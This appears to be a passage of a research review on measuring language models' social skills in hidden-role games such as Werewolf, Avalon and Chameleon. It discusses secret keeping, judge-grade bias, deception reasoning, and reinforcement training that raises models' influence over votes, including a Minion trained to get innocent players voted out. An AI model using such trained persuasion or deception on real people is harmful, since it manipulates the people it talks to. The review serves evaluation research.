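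The grades for keeping secrets suggest that the judge did more than give higher grades to models that won more. On a scale where 0 is best, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.9 and Gemma3-4B −0.8, although GPT-5-mini's rating is 167 points higher. Across all ten models, the correlation between this grade and the rating is only about 0.5.

A blinded test could separate the two explanations. The same judge would grade each game twice, once from the full transcript and once from a version that stops before the final vote and leaves out all scores. If the six-dimension agreement stayed near 81%, the quality of play would predict the result. If it dropped sharply, the judge had mostly been basing its grades on the known result. The researchers could also give some transcripts a false ending while keeping the play identical, so that any change in the grades would be bias.

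The baseline for the shortened transcripts should be about 60%, not 50%, because a judge might recognise a strong model by its fluent style. In the tournament, models did better in about 62% of their comparisons with opponents rated more than 30 points below them, so a judge could get that many right just by recognising the stronger model and picking it.

### Keeping a secret and winning

SocialGym's counts of how often a model keeps a secret avoid this problem because a rule-based program produces them. The table compares these counts with the models' ratings in hidden-role games. Each number is a correlation with an outside test, calculated across the ten models.

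| Measure in SocialGym | General knowledge and reasoning (two tests) | FANToM (what others know) | PrivacyLens (privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in hidden-role games | 0.81 and 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Secret kept in Chameleon and Spyfall | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.85 and 0.91 | 0.76 and 0.65 |
| Judge's grade for secrets | 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Winning correlates with general knowledge scores but only weakly with privacy scores. Secret keeping shows the opposite pattern, and both winning and secret keeping correlate with FANToM scores. The comparison covers only ten models, but the secret-keeping count seems to measure something other than winning.

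Another privacy test, ConfAIde, seemed to contradict this only when He and colleagues scored the models' whole answers. Its correlations with the two counts and the judge's grade were then −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56, but they rose to 0.37, 0.73 and 0.19 when the researchers scored only the reply that each answer suggested. ConfAIde records a leak whenever an answer names the person whose secret is at stake, and the two larger Gemma models often did so while explaining how their suggested reply would protect that person.

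The Chameleon count is also incomplete, because it covers only the clue stage of the game. The players who know the secret word, called Citizens, first give clues and then discuss whom to suspect. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o have perfect scores because they never gave the word as a clue. But in the discussion, GPT-5-mini's Citizens named it in 70% of games and GPT-4o's in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and one of them then explained that these all pointed to rugby.

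If a Citizen names the secret word in a message, the Chameleon sees it too, and a caught Chameleon gets to guess the word. It guessed correctly in 63% of games where a Citizen had named the word and in 15% of games where none had. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at finding the Chameleon, with 82% of its votes correct, but when it played against itself, the Chameleon won all 30 games. Citizens leaking the word is probably a large part of the reason, although GPT-5-mini may also be harder to catch when it plays the Chameleon. The prompt didn't warn Citizens that the Chameleon reads their messages, so a one-line reminder might prevent many of the leaks.

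In Insider, a model can get a good detection score by playing badly. The group has to find the Insider's secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, and everyone loses if nobody finds it. Qwen3-1.7B's questions got a "yes" only 16% of the time, compared with 39% to 71% for the other models, so the Insider often had to be the one to say the word, which gave it away. One Citizen would accuse it and the others would copy the accusation word for word. Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens caught the Insider in 76% of games in which somebody found the word. GPT-5-mini's Citizens, who tend to find the word together, caught it in only 26%.

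### Four models in WereAlign and Foaster

WereAlign and the Foaster tournament have four models in common. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of correct answers in WereAlign, from Song and colleagues, and the last two are Foaster's Elo ratings for each side.

| Model | Average of five abilities | Deception reasoning | Opponent-role inference | Rating as werewolf | Rating as villager |
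|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 69.5 | 56.1 | 1163 | 1360 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6 | 56.2 | 50.7 | 1103 | 1273 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8 | 43.1 | 57.5 | 1107 | 1239 |

The WereAlign average ranks the four models in the same order as the villager ratings, except that the top two are swapped. The rank correlation is 0.8, but four models in random order would match at least this well one time in six. The correlation with the werewolf ratings is 0.6.

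GPT-5 was by far the best werewolf, yet it came third of the four in deception reasoning. When it played the werewolves, the village eliminated a villager on about 93% of both first and second days. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were about 60% and 44%. Foaster treats this rate as a measure of manipulation, but it is also close to a game result, because werewolves win by getting villagers eliminated.

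There are several possible reasons for the mismatch. WereAlign's deception questions are mostly about finding flaws in other people's stories, which is a different skill from lying well. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped write the questions, which may have affected the scores. In Foaster's version of the game, GPT-5 often won the election for mayor, and the mayor breaks ties in the vote. Being good at winning elections is therefore an advantage in that game, but WereAlign doesn't measure it.

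SocialGym and WereAlign both tested three of the same models. GPT-5-mini is the strongest of the three on both, but the other two are ordered differently. Qwen3-32B scores well above Gemma3-27B in WereAlign (46.7% to 36.2%) but has a lower hidden-role rating in SocialGym (1026 to 1054). This may be because Qwen3-32B ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off in SocialGym and with default settings in WereAlign.

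### Removing the discussion

Comparing models can't show whether an ability causes wins, since strong models tend to be better at many things. Changing the game while keeping the models the same is more informative. He et al. replayed 270 games of Werewolf with the same models, roles and deals, but without discussion. The seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time. The other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give, and the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it.

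Removing the discussion also takes away a chance to think before voting, so the researchers replaced each speech with private reasoning. GPT-5-mini's villagers did even worse, winning 22% of their games. So the benefit of discussion came from what the players told each other. Some of that is persuasion, but much of it may just be the seer passing on a fact.

Voting accuracy and wins also fell together when GPT-5-mini followed bad advice. The researchers had it write a Werewolf strategy guide from the rules alone, then criticise and revise the guide twice. The guide recommended "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote against somebody and watches for anyone who defends that person. With this advice, the share of villagers' votes cast against werewolves fell from 68% to 48%, and the villagers' win rate fell from 63% to 40%.

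### Learning from wins alone

The most detailed evidence comes from an October 2026 training study by Zhang and colleagues. They used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a program scores a model's behaviour and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model learns social skills by winning, rewarding it for wins should be enough to teach them.

In their first experiments, the trained model took one seat in each of six social games, with fixed, untrained models in the others. It earned 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. The training method has the model play a group of comparable games and gives each game an advantage

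A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the game's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Everything the model did in a game with a positive advantage becomes more likely.

This makes it hard to learn from wins. If the model loses every game in a group, R equals μ each time and it learns nothing. A model that wins 10% of its games would lose all eight games in a group about 43% of the time. When it does win, its good and bad remarks get the same credit.

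The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in Spyfall it changed little. Secret Hitler had the highest rewards, but its final value of 0.63 was close to its average of 0.61, so it is unclear how much the model learned. Some of the swings may be due to luck, especially because the model kept changing roles.

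The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. If the good side succeeds in its missions, the Assassin can still win the game for the evil side by correctly naming Merlin, a good player who knows who the evil players are. When Zhang and colleagues kept the model in this role throughout training, its wins increased steadily, still with no reward except for winning. Training the model only as Merlin, only as an ordinary good player or only as an ordinary evil player gave no clear improvement.

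The Assassin also started saying less during the missions, giving short replies that agreed with the others, and concentrated on the final guess. A rater grading its speeches would probably have given it lower scores as its play improved. Wins seem to be a useful training signal when one ability, here identifying Merlin, decides most of the result.

### Training one ability at a time

Zhang and colleagues next rewarded specific abilities. To train role inference, they showed a model part of a game and scored its guesses about which side each player was on. To train influence in Avalon, they used their before-and-after comparison of team votes and rewarded the model when the vote went the way the model was supposed to push it.

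A second influence task used One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with a single vote. The model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins with them. It chose an innocent player and earned its reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. For role inference, the table shows accuracy before and after training. For the other measures, it shows gains, probably in percentage points.

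| Model | Sides in Avalon | Werewolves in Werewolf | Target result in Avalon team votes | Votes for Minion's target | Minion's side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 | +21.3 | +11.8 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 | +12.5 | +3.2 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 | +10.6 | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +18.1 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
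| DeepSeek-7B | unfinished | 0.29 to 0.38 | +16.3 | +28.7 | +48.0 |

Every completed run improved. In a standard game of Avalon, a model that calls everyone good would be right for 57% to 67% of players, depending on the number of players. Qwen2.5-7B began no better than that, but its final accuracy of 78% is clearly higher.

Training also changed how Qwen2.5-7B used evidence. Before training, its accuracy fell from about 58% at the first mission to 41% at the third, although it had more evidence by then. After training, its accuracy rose from 71% to 80% over the same missions. In Werewolf, the researchers ran the role-inference training four times from different random starting points. The reward rose by 15 to 36 percentage points in every run, and longer answers didn't explain the gains.

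DeepSeek-7B improved least at finding werewolves and most at steering votes. This is some evidence that the two abilities are separate, though it may just mean that one task was easier for that model to learn.

The last two columns rise together almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence about how persuasion relates to winning in general. The Minion's game has only one vote, and the Minion's side wins if that vote spares the werewolf, so a measure of moving votes away from the werewolf is nearly a measure of winning.

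The Avalon team votes are better evidence of influence because they include a comparison with how the other players would have voted anyway. After training, messages moved more of those players' votes in the intended direction. DeepSeek-7B's messages also became shorter, so its improvement didn't come just from writing more.

### When influence loses games

A good score for influence can make a team lose. Suppose a villager names a suspect who is a werewolf with probability r. The village follows the villager with probability f, and otherwise makes its own choice, which is right with probability g. The chance of eliminating a werewolf is then

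P = f × r + (1 − f) × g

More influence means a higher f, which helps only if the villager is right more often than the village (r > g). Suppose the village is right 40% of the time. If the villager is right only 30% of the time, raising f from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the chance of a correct decision from 38% to 34%. If the villager is right 60% of the time, the same increase raises that chance from 44% to 52%.

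A prompting experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, at least for one model. They gave the village side in Werewolf one of four prompts, without any training. One prompt had the model state its beliefs about hidden roles, another had it plan how to influence the other players, a third combined the two, and the fourth included neither. The table gives the village's win rate.

| Model | Neither | Role inference only | Influence planning only | Both |
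|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12% when it planned how to influence other players without working out their roles. When it did both, it won 34% of games, its best result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that coordinating votes based on poor beliefs can strengthen mistaken suspicions.

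The other four models don't show this. Influence planning alone helped each of them, and for three of them the combined gain was slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. The size of Qwen3-4B's drop is also uncertain. If each prompt was tested on 100 games, which would fit the model's round percentages, a fall from 21% to 12% could be due to chance, but a gap between 12% and 34% almost certainly couldn't.

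Even so, under the formula, an influence score could be accurate and still have no correlation with wins. If some persuasive models are good at finding werewolves and others aren't, their effects on the results could cancel out. A weak correlation with winning is therefore not enough to reject a dimension score, and researchers would need to look at influence and role inference together.

### Training a whole team

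In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one model to play every role on a side. They rewarded it for role inference, influence and certain helpful events, and penalized it for invalid output and for illegally revealing hidden information. They did not reward winning, so the win rate served as a separate check.

In six-player Werewolf, the team's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, while its role-inference score rose from about 0.05 to 0.70 and its influence score from 0.10 to over 0.60. Its win rate also rose from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon.

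This is the strongest evidence so far that dimension scores and results can improve together, but the reward was closely tied to winning. One of the helpful events is eliminating an opponent, and the village wins Werewolf by eliminating all the werewolves. The influence score for the village also rises when other players follow the model in voting out a werewolf, so a team that gets better at these things will, almost by definition, win more.

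Role inference is less closely tied to winning, since a model can identify every werewolf and still lose the vote. In nine-player Werewolf, role inference improved early in training and then became erratic while the win rate kept rising. The later wins may therefore have come more from coordinated voting than from better deduction. Training one team only on role inference and another only on influence would show how much each contributes.

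It is also unclear how much of the influence was persuasion. The same model played every villager, so most of the players who followed its suggestions were copies of itself. They could have learned a simple convention, such as voting for whomever the first speaker names. This would raise both the influence score and the win rate, but it might fail with a different model or a person on the team. Putting one trained villager among untrained teammates would be a fairly easy way to test this.

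The contrast with training on wins alone is also hard to interpret, because that experiment trained a single player in changing roles, while this one trained a whole side together. Zhang and colleagues mention that rewarding wins was also unstable in early runs of the team version. This supports their explanation, but a full comparison would need training runs that differ only in the reward.

### New opponents

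Zhang and colleagues tested whether a trained team had learned only to beat the opponents it trained against. The nine-player village team played 100 games against each of nine models, which played the werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. It won 94% of games against Qwen3.7-Max, a much larger model than the ones in the training experiments.

In these results, one team faced nine different opponents. Across the nine, the win rate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with role inference, 0.78 with the share of werewolves the village voted out, and 0.50 with influence. Wins and ability scores generally rose and fell together, but nine opponents are too few to conclude that role inference matters more than the other two.

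However, the opponents never learned from their defeats. People playing as werewolves who lost 19 games out of 20 to the same team would look for its habits and exploit them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training both sides at once could lead to quite different behaviour. They also point out that people may react to confidence or uncertainty differently from language models. No people played in these games, so the study can't show that the trained model would persuade or understand people better.

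### Ratings of the trained team

Zhang and colleagues also collected 178 ratings of complete nine-player games, 89 each for the original and trained models. The raters didn't know which model they were grading. They were asked to judge whether beliefs fit the evidence available at the time and whether speeches and votes made sense, and not to give a high score merely because the village had won. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

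| Dimension | Original | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 | +1.09 |
| Social reading | 1.35 | 2.25 | +0.90 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 | +1.16 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 | +0.36 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 | +1.17 |

In 74 pairs of games matched by opponent, the trained model had a higher overall rating in 42, the same rating in 25 and a lower rating in 7. The differences in the matched pairs were statistically significant on every measure except human-like play. The trained model still made repetitive accusations and abruptly changed its suspicions. Its average ratings remained below the middle of the scale, which is surprisingly low for a team that wins most of its games.

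The lower gain for human-like play suggests that raters weren't just giving the trained model higher marks for everything. But they saw all the roles, votes and eliminations, so they could easily work out who had won, and knowing this may have affected their ratings despite the instruction.

This influence is hard to remove from the averages because the original model probably lost most of its games and the trained model probably won most of its own. Comparing only the games that each model lost would help. If the trained model still got better ratings than the original in those games, winning or losing couldn't explain the difference.

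Zhang and colleagues are also unclear about who the raters were. They write that all 178 ratings came from invited people, but they also refer to a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the werewolf models. This suggests a model did some of the rating. If it rated the 74 matched pairs, people may have supplied only 15 of the 89 ratings for each model. The improvement was about the same without the games against Qwen3.7-Plus, so bias towards that opponent doesn't explain it. But a judge model that could see the result would have the same weakness as the one in SocialGym.
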